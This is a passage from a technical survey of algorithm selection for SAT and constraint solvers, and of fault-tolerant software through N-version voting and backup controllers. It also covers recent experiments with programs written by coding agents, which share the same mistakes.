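SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition, where more than 30 solvers took part. In the handmade category, it came first on unsatisfiable formulas and on the mixed set, and second on satisfiable formulas. In the random category, it came first on the mixed set and third on unsatisfiable formulas, while local search solvers took all the medals for satisfiable formulas. These results are stronger evidence than the team's own tests because the organisers chose the problems and ran the solvers.

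Dietterich illustrates the benefit with the HANDMADE benchmark, which he says has 1,490 problems with a limit of 1,200 seconds each. The best single solver, March_dl04, solves 80% of them, SATzilla solves 92% and the oracle solves 100%. SATzilla therefore closes about 60% of the gap between the best single solver and the oracle.

The 80% matches the tables of Xu and colleagues. The 1,490 problems are the full collection, before the researchers removed every problem that none of their seven solvers could solve in time. The oracle had to score 100% because those problems were removed. Across all categories, only about 68% of the problems remained, and the final test used 30% of those. The 92% comes from a graph. Xu and colleagues write that SATzilla solved 13% more problems than the best solver, which means about 90% if the 13% is relative, or 93% if it is in percentage points.

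Pre-solving handled about half the HANDMADE problems before they reached the selector. March_dl04 solved 47.7% of them in its first 5 seconds, and SAPS solved 5.3% of the rest. March_dl04 would have solved its share if it had run alone, so pre-solving added at most SAPS's share, which was under 3% of all problems. The two pre-solvers followed by March_dl04 would therefore have solved between 80% and 83%, and choosing a solver accounts for roughly the remaining 9 to 12 percentage points. This estimate ignores the few seconds spent on features and mixes figures from slightly different samples.

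A second round of experiments gives exact figures. Xu and colleagues added problems from the 2007 competition and twelve more solvers, and kept every problem that any of the 19 solvers could solve:

| System | HANDMADE problems solved | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| March_dl04, the single best | 72.4% | 408 |
| SATzilla as entered in 2007 | 80.4% | 284 |
| Same design, more solvers and training problems | 87.4% | 203 |
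| New design, trained on HANDMADE problems | 95.6% | 131 |
| New design, trained on all categories | 88.0% | 215 |

The best version used one pre-solver, March_ks, which solved 39.0% of the problems in 5 seconds. Handing the remaining problems to the selector brought the total to 95.6%. March_ks would have solved only 63.9% if it had run until the time limit, so here the choice of solver mattered more than pre-solving.

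The benefit was smaller on industrial problems, where the new design solved 93.1%, against 85.9% for the single best solver. Large industrial formulas are also slow to analyse. On 29% of the problems left after pre-solving, computing the features took too long, so the backup solver ran without any prediction.

### Detecting a wrong answer

When a solver finds a solution, substituting the values into the formula confirms it almost at once, so SATzilla can stop there.

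When a solver answers "unsatisfiable", there are no values to substitute, so it has to supply a proof. The proof for the four-clause formula above is short. The first two clauses can both hold only if *a* is true, and the last two only if *a* is false. Proofs for large formulas contain a great many such steps, which another program can check one by one.

*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the competition checks solvers' answers. Entrants in the main track choose among checkers whose developers have formally proved them correct. A solver has 5,000 seconds to find its answer, and the checker has 45,000 seconds to check it. If the checker runs out of time, the problem counts as unsolved. The competition disqualifies a solver that gives wrong values or reports "unsatisfiable" for a formula with a known solution. Checking takes roughly as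 long as solving, although one newer proof format is much faster to check.

SATzilla's pipeline doesn't include a proof check, so a faulty solver could end a run with a false "unsatisfiable", and the other solvers would never run. A portfolio is more exposed to this risk than a single program because each added solver may have its own bugs.

A timeout needs no checker, but the system notices it only when the time is gone.

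### Schedules as a remedy for bad choices

According to Bischl and colleagues, the main disadvantage of picking one solver is that the system can't recover from a bad pick. The alternative is a schedule, which gives each of several solvers a limited time. SATzilla already runs its pre-solvers on a short schedule, but that schedule is the same for every problem and lasts only seconds.

Amadini, Gabbrielli and Mauro (2013), in *SUNNY*, build a new schedule for each problem. Their program works on constraint problems, whose variables can take more than two values. It has no regression. It looks up the *k* past problems whose features are most similar to the new one and divides the time according to which solvers succeeded on them. Their example has four solvers, five similar problems and a limit of 1,800 seconds. The table gives running times in seconds, with a dash for a timeout:

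| Solver | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | *p*₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | – | – | 3 | – | 278 |
| *s*₂ | – | 593 | – | – | – |
| *s*₃ (backup) | – | – | 36 | 1,452 | – |
| *s*₄ | – | – | – | 122 | 60 |

SUNNY first finds the smallest set of solvers that together solve as many of the five problems as possible. No set solves *p*₁, and three sets of three solvers solve the other four. SUNNY breaks the tie by average time and selects *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₄. Each solver then gets one time slot for every problem it solved, so *s*₁ gets two, *s*₂ one and *s*₄ two. The unsolved *p*₁ adds one slot for the backup solver *s*₃. SUNNY divides the 1,800 seconds available into six slots of 300 seconds each. It runs the solvers in order of their average time on the five problems, starting with *s*₄ for 600 seconds, then *s*₁ for 600, *s*₃ for 300 and *s*₂ for 300.

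If the new problem behaves like *p*₄ or *p*₅, *s*₄ solves it in about two minutes or less. If it behaves like *p*₃, *s*₄ runs for 600 seconds without solving it, and *s*₁ then solves it in 3. The schedule solves all three kinds of problem, while no single solver solves more than two of them. It fails on a problem like *p*₂, because *s*₂ needs 593 seconds and gets only 300. A better schedule for this table would give 300 seconds to *s*₁, 300 to *s*₄ and the remaining 1,200 to *s*₂, which would solve all four problems that any solver can solve. But five past problems are little evidence, and a schedule that fits them exactly may not fit the next problem.

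In tests with 11 solvers and 4,642 problems, SUNNY's simple rule solved 77.8% of the problems, compared with 51.6% for the single best solver, and closed 93% of the gap between that solver and the oracle. CPHydra, an earlier system that searches for the schedule with the best chance of success, solved 73.2%, even though Amadini and colleagues didn't count the time it takes to compute its schedules. Their reconstruction of SATzilla's method solved 75.9%. That is only two points below SUNNY, and the difference may be partly because the reconstruction omitted SATzilla's pre-solvers. A cleaner comparison used the same similar problems as SUNNY to pick just one solver, and this did significantly worse than SUNNY's schedule. Giving every solver equal time also did significantly worse.

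These figures come from simulations using recorded running times. When the team built and ran the system, it solved 77.7%. SUNNY's schedules were usually short, with an average of between 1.2 and 1.4 solvers before it added the backup solver.

### How much each solver contributes

A solver's *marginal contribution* is the number of problems the portfolio could no longer solve without it. In SUNNY's example table, *s*₂ solves one problem and each of the other solvers solves two. But removing *s*₂ would reduce the portfolio's coverage from four problems to three, while removing any one of the others would leave it at four. Two identical solvers have no marginal contribution, however good they are, because each solves every problem the other does.

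A solver named TTS solved only 41.1% of the HANDMADE problems when it ran alone, far fewer than March_dl04, but SATzilla chose it for 11.5% of the problems left after pre-solving, and it solved 91.7% of those. SATzilla gave another solver, Eureka, 5.8% of the problems, and Eureka solved all of them in a third of a second on average. Xu and colleagues conclude that more such specialists would improve SATzilla substantially. How often SATzilla picks a solver doesn't quite measure that solver's marginal contribution, since another solver might have solved the same problems.

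Large collections of solvers often contain a lot of duplication. Bischl and colleagues correlated the running times of every pair in a set of 31 SAT solvers and found four groups of solvers that behave alike. They suggest that a portfolio may need only one solver from each group.

### Problems unlike the training problems

A selector learns which solvers suit the problems in its training set, and it has no basis for choosing well on problems unlike those. Researchers usually test selectors by randomly splitting one collection of problems into training and test sets, so each test problem is likely to resemble some of the training problems. SUNNY's test and SATzilla's first test both used this kind of split.

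The medals are better evidence, because SATzilla trained on problems from 2002 to 2006 and was then tested on new ones from 2007, though the categories stayed the same. When Xu and colleagues later added 2007 problems to the HANDMADE test set, the original SATzilla's lead over March_dl04 shrank from about 12 points to 8, partly because a wider set of solvers now determined which problems counted. The original SATzilla also earned only 93.5% of March_dl04's score under the competition's rules, which reward speed and give more credit for problems that few other solvers can solve.

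Training SATzilla on a broader mix of problems improves its results on such a mix, but can make it worse on a single category. The new design solved 92.9% of all problems with separate predictions for each category, and 91.1% without them. But on HANDMADE problems, the version trained on everything was 7.6 points behind the specialised version. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to the classifier, which often misclassified unsatisfiable HANDMADE formulas as satisfiable.

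Feature computation can fail altogether on newer problems. Szeider (2026), in *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings*, cites a 2024 finding by Shavit and Hoos that SATzilla's original feature program couldn't process more than a fifth of modern SAT competition problems. On problems it can't process, SATzilla would fall back on its backup solver and become an ordinary single-solver system. This is much safer than choosing a solver from meaningless features. A fixed pre-solving stage and a schedule give similar protection, because neither relies entirely on one prediction.

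### Competition rules on portfolios

A portfolio that wins with other people's solvers takes attention away from the people who wrote them, and Bischl and colleagues report that such victories could cause resentment. From 2013 the SAT competitions excluded solvers that explicitly combined more than two component algorithms. SATzilla's developers, by contrast, had argued that a selector shows the value of specialised solvers that would never win alone. Both arguments can be right, because a portfolio rewards work on specialised solvers even though the portfolio itself wins the medal.

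The SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* still bar "pure portfolios" of solvers by different groups. Other combinations must use different solving methods, such as tree search and local search, not just different settings of one method. Teams that wrote all their own code are exempt, as is the Cloud track. According to *Competition Tracks*, the same limits apply to solvers that AI has written or tuned, which compete for a separate award.

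SMT-COMP, a competition for solvers that handle arithmetic and other theories as well as logic, generally doesn't allow portfolios either. The MiniZinc Challenge (2026) accepts them in an open class.

The medals therefore no longer show whether selection beats the single best SAT solver. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that even the exempt Cloud track had only one qualified entrant in 2026. But the published results show that selection could solve more problems. In 2014 the best of 35 solvers solved 77% of the problems in one track, and perfect selection would have solved 92%. In 2025 the main-track winner solved 327 of 400 problems, 173 of them satisfiable and 154 unsatisfiable, while CaDiCaL solved 161 unsatisfiable ones. Perfect selection between these two would solve at least 334, and perfect selection among all 26 solvers might do much better. But at least 12 of the 26 have the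 name of one solver, Kissat, in their own, so many of them probably fail on the same problems.

### Selection against the single best today

Szeider tested two selectors on 11 collections of recorded runs from ASlib. One is a *random forest*, a standard classifier that averages many decision trees, trained on features that experts designed. The other, ZeroFolio, uses no knowledge of the subject. It shuffles the lines of the problem file, keeps the first 10,000 characters and passes them to a commercial embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. It then finds the ten past problems with the most similar numbers and picks the solver that did best on them, giving closer problems more weight. An unsolved problem counts as ten times the time limit.

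| Collection | Number of solvers | Gap closed by the random forest | Gap closed by ZeroFolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint problems, 2013 | 11 | 74% | 89% |
| SAT, all categories, 2012 | 31 | 75% | 68% |
| SAT, industrial, 2003–2016 | 10 | 20% | 27% |
| Mixed-integer programs, 2016 | 5 | 5% | 18% |
| Satisfying as many clauses as possible, 2016 | 19 | −21% | 55% |
| Finding one graph inside another, 2015 | 7 | −22% | 33% |

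A negative figure means the selector did worse than the single best solver. The random forest had negative figures on two of the 11 collections, while ZeroFolio's average result was never negative. The features may not be the cause, because the random forest predicts which solver is best and treats all mistakes alike, whereas ZeroFolio takes the actual running times into account. SATzilla's developers avoided the random forest's weakness by predicting running times. On industrial SAT problems, both selectors close about a quarter of the gap. The collections are about ten years old, so the solvers in them are older than the selectors being tested.

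In *GraphBench* (2025), most selectors that used SATzilla's features to choose among modern SAT solvers did no better than the single best solver, while neural networks that read the formula as a graph did better. The benefit grew with the time limit, because computing the features took up a smaller share of it. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) measures the length of the route that a solver finds in a fixed time. Its selector closed 73% of the gap with a 10-second limit and 66% with a 60-second limit.

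How much a selector gains depends heavily on the mix of problems. *Instance-Aware Algorithm Selection for Maximum Clique via a Dual-Channel Graph Neural Architecture* (2025) applies a selector to finding the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to one another. The selector ran about eight times as fast as the single best solver overall. It cut timeouts from 29% to 5% on highly structured networks, but the single best solver remained competitive on random networks, so there would be little reason to build a selector for those alone.

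## Voting among independently written programs

Unlike a SAT solver's solution, most programs' answers are hard to check. Checking the rudder angle computed by a flight-control program, for example, requires computing it another way, and that calculation may also be wrong. In the 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed *N-version programming*, in which *N* teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to one another. All *N* programs run on every input, and the system uses the output that a majority of them agree on.

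Hardware engineers were already running three copies of a component so that two could outvote one that broke. Running three copies of the same program wouldn't help, because software doesn't wear out and every copy has the same bugs. Separate teams therefore write different programs, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, show how much the benefit of voting depends on the programs failing independently. If three programs fail independently and each fails once in a million runs, a majority vote among them fails only about three times in a trillion.

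Numbers that small attracted aircraft makers because regulators require that a catastrophic failure of flight controls should not happen in the whole life of a fleet. Engineers usually take this to mean at most one failure in a billion hours, far more hours than anyone can test (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*). Avizienis also suggested that voting could save money, since each program would need less testing.

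### Twenty-seven programs for one task

By the mid-1980s Airbus and the Swedish railways were running pairs of separately written programs that disconnected a system or turned signals red when they disagreed. Nobody had properly tested whether such programs fail independently until Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Their experiment used 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a Pascal program to the same specification, which came from an aerospace company's simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, tests fifteen mostly geometric conditions, and determines whether to launch an interceptor. One condition is whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius.

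A program entered the experiment only after it had passed 200 random test inputs. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each program, because a common test would have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs. For each input a program produced 241 yes-or-no results, and they counted a failure if any differed from those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests. They estimated that a million unusual radar events would take about twenty years of real use to occur.

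Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times, about half of all the failures in the experiment. A program with that failure rate has a 14% chance of passing 200 random tests, but one with the average rate of 0.07% has an 87% chance, so the acceptance test could not detect many of the remaining faults.

To test for independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how often programs with these failure rates should fail together by chance. If program *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ, and the programs are independent, the probabilities that none fails and that exactly one fails are

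*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

*P*₁ = *P*₀ × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + … + *p*₂₇/(1 − *p*₂₇)]

Two or more then fail with probability *P* = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. Over a million inputs this comes to about 126 joint failures. The programs produced 1,255. The usual measure of such a gap is

*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*))

where *K* is the observed number of joint failures and *n* the number of inputs. A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence with 99% confidence, and here *z* was 100.51.

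The larger coincidences are more striking still:

| Programs failing on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs. With independent failures, the same failure rates would make even one such input unlikely.

Voting still helped a great deal. The table implies that a vote among three randomly chosen programs would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for a single random program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure for three would have been about 1. Since no more than eight programs failed on any input, a vote among all 27 would have been right every time, but six of the programs were also right every time on their own.

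### Shared mistakes and shared failures

Several programmers made the same mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. One way to check is to measure the angle at one point between the directions to the other two. The points are on one line if the angle is 0°, with the other two points on the same side, or 180°, with them on opposite sides, but some programmers forgot the 180° case. This mistake made one of their programs fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program failed on all 37 of those. Independent failures at those rates would almost never overlap in a million inputs.

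Programs that share a mistake may still rarely fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes it wrong in borderline cases. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but two or more of them failed on the same input only eight times. Conversely, Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Counting identical bugs is therefore a poor way to estimate how often programs will fail together.

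About half of the 45 faults appeared in two or more programs. In the early analysis, every such fault appeared at both universities, so shared teaching is not an obvious explanation. Even the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had several faults in common with others.

### The dispute

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, attacked the experiment for several years. They mainly objected that Knight and Leveson had not really tested N-version programming, which the critics described as a disciplined process with rules for isolating teams and handling questions. They thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. They also said that the task was too small, that the programmers were classroom programmers, that the 200 tests were inadequate, and that experiments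 at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had produced different results.

Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published definition of the method and had isolated their programmers at least as well, some of them by 3,000 miles. Students had also written the programs in the UCLA experiments. As for the different results, the UCLA group had counted identical faults and had never tested whether failures were independent. Its main experiment ran six programs on 1,000 inputs. At the rate Knight and Leveson observed, joint failures would have occurred only about once in 1,000 inputs even among their 27 programs, so an experiment of that size could hardly have shown whether failures were independent.

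They also argued that the UCLA programs had less room to differ. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms and intermediate results so that the voter could compare the programs at several points during a calculation. The launch-interceptor specification left these choices to the programmer. They thought more testing would not necessarily have helped, because people who write tests tend to overlook the same cases as people who write programs. A study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused joint failures.

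Joseph pointed out that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed and the voter could have detected that there was no majority. They replied that a system with no answer has also failed, and that voting separately on each of the 241 results gave the same outcome. The right definition of failure depends on the use, because a railway can stop its trains when the programs disagree, but a landing aircraft needs an answer.

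The strongest support for Knight and Leveson came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. The team, which included Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. It is less clear how much voting helped in that experiment. Knight and Leveson's figures, from an early report, imply that a vote of three failed about 30 times less often than a single program. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, gives a factor of only four, which he calls a statistically unbiased estimate.

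The critics were partly right that the process matters. Bishop describes a later flight-control experiment that followed a stricter version of the UCLA method. Seven of its 12 programs were free of known faults after one acceptance test and 11 after another, and no similar fault appeared in more than two programs. After the first test, a vote among three programs was on average about 13 times as reliable as a single program. Bishop attributes this largely to better programs with fewer common faults. The result doesn't contradict Knight and Leveson, who claimed that independence failed for their task and that nobody should assume it in a safety calculation, not that voting is useless.

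### Why separate programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee explained the result in a NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), a year before Knight and Leveson published their full paper. They imagine a large population of programmers who could have written a program for the task, and define *q*(*x*) as the share whose program would fail on input *x*. *q*(*x*) is near zero for easy inputs and higher for harder ones.

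Now pick two programmers at random, without any contact between them. On a particular input *x*, each program fails with probability *q*(*x*), and both fail with probability *q*(*x*)². So for any one input the failures really are independent. But nobody knows which input will come next, and the average over all inputs is

P(both fail) = E[*q*(*x*)²] = (E[*q*(*x*)])² + Var(*q*(*x*))

The first term, the average failure rate squared, is how often two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In nearly any real task, some inputs are harder than others, so separately written programs will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, however well their authors are isolated. One program's failure suggests that the input is hard, so the other program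 is more likely to fail too.

In Knight and Leveson's data, nearly all of the joint failures come from the variance. An average pair of their programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, and the square of the average failure rate would account for only about 0.5 of those 13.

This matters even when no input is very hard. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, 99% of inputs cause no failures, and even the hardest of the rest cause only 10% of programs to fail. A single program fails on about 0.02% of inputs. Two programs fail together on about six inputs in a million, roughly 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The vote would need 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

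The same reasoning gives the failure rate of a vote among any odd number *N* of programs. With *m* = (*N* + 1)/2 for the smallest majority,

*P*_*N* = E[ Σ from *k* = *m* to *N* of C(*N*, *k*) *q*(*x*)^*k* (1 − *q*(*x*))^(*N* − *k*) ]

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs out of *N*. If every *q*(*x*) is below one half, voting beats a single random program on average, and enough programs will make the failure rate as small as you like. But on an input that most programmers get wrong, voting does harm. If *q*(*x*) is 0.6, one program fails with probability 60% and a vote of three with probability 64.8%, and adding more programs makes it worse. This can happen when a specification misleads most of its readers.

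Bishop describes how the structure of a task can make some inputs harder. Suppose a program answers "yes" if any one of several conditions is true, and a bug affects one of the conditions. The bug can't change the answer while another condition is true, so it shows only on inputs where all the others are false. A completely different bug in another program can show on the same inputs. If those inputs make up a fraction *s* of the total, and the bugs give wrong values independently at rates *a* and *b*, the programs fail with probabilities *as* and *bs* and fail together with probability *abs*. That is 1/*s* times the product of the two failure rates, or ten times if *s* is a tenth. The launch-interceptor task has many such steps, so Bishop thinks it may be something of a worst case.

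### Making the programs differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's result is about programmers drawn from one population. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), asked what happens if the teams have to use different methods. An input may then be hard for one method and easy for another. If *q*_A(*x*) and *q*_B(*x*) are the chances that programs written by methods A and B fail on *x*, then

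P(both fail) = E[*q*_A(*x*)] × E[*q*_B(*x*)] + Cov(*q*_A(*x*), *q*_B(*x*))

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose that programs written by method A fail on 2% of one half of the inputs and never on the other half, while programs written by method B do the opposite. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs overall. Two programs by method A fail together on 0.02% of inputs, twice the 0.01% that independence would give, but a program by A and a program by B never fail together. Littlewood concludes more generally, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, that deliberately different designs could in theory do better than independent ones.

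In a study of three reactor-protection programs from England, Norway and Finland, Bishop reports that some faults in similar functions never caused joint failures. When one program was wrong it always answered 1, and when the other was wrong it always answered 0, so they could not both be wrong on the same input. Nobody had planned this, and other pairs of faults in the study were strongly positively correlated.

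It's hard to know in advance which differences will help. In the experiments he reviewed, Bishop found little relation between the number of common faults and programming language, the obvious thing to vary. Some differences also have drawbacks. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because the teams would have had to limit their contact with system engineers, and that contact helps guard against mistakes in the requirements. Airbus did use different programs, but the certification of its aircraft did not rely on them.

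Testing can't show whether programs in very reliable systems fail independently either. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they are independent, a pair fails together about once in ten billion hours. If the pair actually fails together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, 100 years of testing would still probably show no joint failure, and the programs could be mistaken for independent ones.

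Littlewood and colleagues make a more modest case for using several versions. They argue that software projects vary a lot in quality, so a buyer of one program may get a bad one, and voting among several helps protect against this.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Cost used to be the main practical obstacle to N-version programming, since three teams cost about three times as much as one. Coding agents, language models that write, run and correct programs, have made extra versions cheap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with these agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model for three programs, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

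Again the failures were not independent. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected under independence. This ratio is lower than the factor of 10 in 1986 because one very bad program inflates the expected number. That program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than all the others put together, and about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures involve it. Without it, only about 31 joint failures would be expected, while nearly all of the observed ones would remain.

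Nearly all the joint failures came from one geometrical mistake. Two of the conditions concern whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three points and can be much larger. Take the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1). A circle of radius 5 contains all three, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with this mistake reports that the points don't fit, although they do.

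The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Using different programming languages gave little protection. Of the 146 cross-language pairs whose failures Ron and colleagues could compare, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Pairs from different agent systems often did too. Ron and colleagues trace many of the failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. That explanation fits some smaller faults in comparing angles, but the circle mistake is a geometry error, like the forgotten 180° case of 1986.

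Ron and colleagues then held votes among all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three. They call this drop the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Most of that fall comes from outvoting the one very bad program. Its failures outside the shared 419 inputs raise the average for single programs by about 209, and in a vote of three the other two programs nearly always cancel them. Leaving it out changes the comparison:

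| Programs included | Average failures, one program | Average failures, vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 387 | 131 |
| The 47 others | 173 | 123 |

Voting reduces failures by 66% when the worst program is included and by 29% when it is not, so about four-fifths of the original improvement comes from reducing the risk of relying on that program. Voting helps much less against the shared mistake. A program picked at random has a 37.5% chance of failing on the 419 inputs, and a vote of three still has a 31% chance. Larger votes would do better, and a vote among all 48 would never have failed, because the 30 programs without the mistake would have outvoted the 18 with it.

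The single best program is again hard to beat. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, so no vote could improve on them, and 32% of the votes of three did worse. The acceptance test can't show which programs to pick, though, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. Every program from one of the five agent systems, OpenAI's Codex, was free of failures, but Ron and colleagues learned this only by comparing the programs with their own reference program on the million inputs.

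Developers can also use the extra programs to find bugs before release, by running them on the same inputs and investigating whenever they disagree. This needs no reference program. Bishop reports that such comparisons found 31 of 33 distinct faults in a repeat of the reactor-protection study, and 18 of 27 in a study of launch-interceptor programs. In the 2026 experiment, the circle mistake would have caused a disagreement about once in every 2,400 inputs. Somebody could then have worked out which group was right and fixed the others. Comparison can't reveal a mistake that all the programs share.

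### Twelve models on 224 problems

Both launch-interceptor experiments used a single task, so the shared mistakes could be peculiar to it. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve language models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared the failures of the rest on about 30 further tests per problem.

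On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 72%. Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts some of this excess, because the comparison treats all tests within each group as equally hard.

Nogueira and colleagues count a program, or a vote, as correct on a problem only if it passes every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. The 0.88 is an average over problems. Pooled across problems, only 68% of the programs that passed the basic tests were fully correct. Votes of three achieved 43% of the gain the researchers calculated for programs that fail independently, and votes of five achieved 44%, so independence would have brought a vote of five to roughly 0.95.

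Their results also show which differences between programs are worth having:

| What the five programs have in common | Share of the independent gain | Share when they differ in this respect |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 24% | 44% |
| Same programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Same style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Asking one model for five programs gives little protection against failure, and asking it to be unconventional hardly helps. Using different models helps more, but how much depends on the models. With five programs voting, the pair whose failures were least alike, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the gain expected if failures were independent. Some pairs of weak models gained almost nothing, and one pair did worse with voting than without it.

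Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs and found that programs that failed different tests often had the same fault. On one problem, which depends on how values are arranged in a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals such as the size of the grid. On another, many programs used a slow method and ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with that fault, and the strongest models wrote none.

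No combination of models was more reliable than the best single one. GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.98 on its own, and the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. All twelve models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so these figures are out of date. Newer models may also share fewer of the simple faults, since the stronger models in the study failed in more distinctive ways. But a stronger model is harder to improve on, and a vote that gives weaker models equal weight can easily be less reliable than the stronger model alone.

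## Switching to a backup controller when a monitor detects trouble

Voting requires several programs that can each do the whole job. Engineers who doubt a complicated program can instead keep a simpler one in reserve and switch to it when something goes wrong, much as an online service switches providers during an outage. The reserve can be slower or less capable, as long as it is more dependable. The hard part is knowing when to switch, because a moving machine has to change programs before any damage occurs.

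### Recovery blocks

Brian Randell's group at Newcastle worked out such an arrangement for ordinary programs in 1975. Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, a reprint of the original paper, aimed it at leftover mistakes in design and not merely at hardware that occasionally malfunctions. A *recovery block* consists of an acceptance test and a list of alternative programs. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, describes how it runs:

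1. The computer runs the first program and saves the old value of every outside variable that the program changes.
2. It applies the acceptance test. If the result passes, the computer ignores the other programs and moves on.
3. If the result fails the test, or the program crashes or runs out of time, the computer restores the old values and runs the next program.
4. If no program passes, the block reports failure to any larger block that contains it, which may have alternatives of its own.

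In Melliar-Smith's example, a program sorts a list of numbers, and an acceptance test checks that the numbers are in order and that their sum hasn't changed. The test takes little computation, but it would accept 3, 3, 3 as the sorted version of 1, 2, 6. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, prevents this error by letting the sorting program rearrange the items but never change them, so that checking the order is enough. A fast, unverified program can then sort the list with a slow, verified one as backup, and the answer is always correct.

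Most acceptance tests are weaker than that. Melliar-Smith assumed that a program goes wrong on a fraction *f* of runs through random coding errors and on a fraction *F* through design mistakes that also affect the alternatives and the test. If the test misses a fraction *g* of the random errors, his approximate formulas for a single block give these rates of undetected error:

without a recovery block: *f* + *F*

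with a recovery block: *gf* + *F*

With *f* at 10 in 10,000, *F* at 1 in 10,000 and *g* at 1%, the rate falls from 11 to 1.1 in 10,000, and shared design mistakes cause about nine-tenths of what remains. A third or fourth alternative makes almost no difference. Melliar-Smith expected the rigorous testing of flight-control software to remove most of the random errors, leaving mainly the shared ones. He concluded that recovery blocks could not by themselves make such software reliable enough. But he passed on a more modest suggestion from NASA staff, which was to keep the first, simple, thoroughly validated version of a program as the backup for newer and more elaborate versions.

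### States from which the backup can recover

Recovery blocks don't suit controllers well because they work by undoing a calculation, and a machine can't undo a movement. Undoing is hard even when only programs are involved. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, describe the "domino effect", in which one error leaves several interacting programs with no way to recover. Controllers also lack a good acceptance test, because there is often no way to tell whether a particular steering command is correct.

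Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described an easier check in a 2001 paper. His *Simplex architecture* combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple, verified backup controller, and a monitor. Before the machine carries out a command from the capable controller, the monitor checks whether the backup could still bring the machine to safety afterwards. If it could, the machine carries out the command, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

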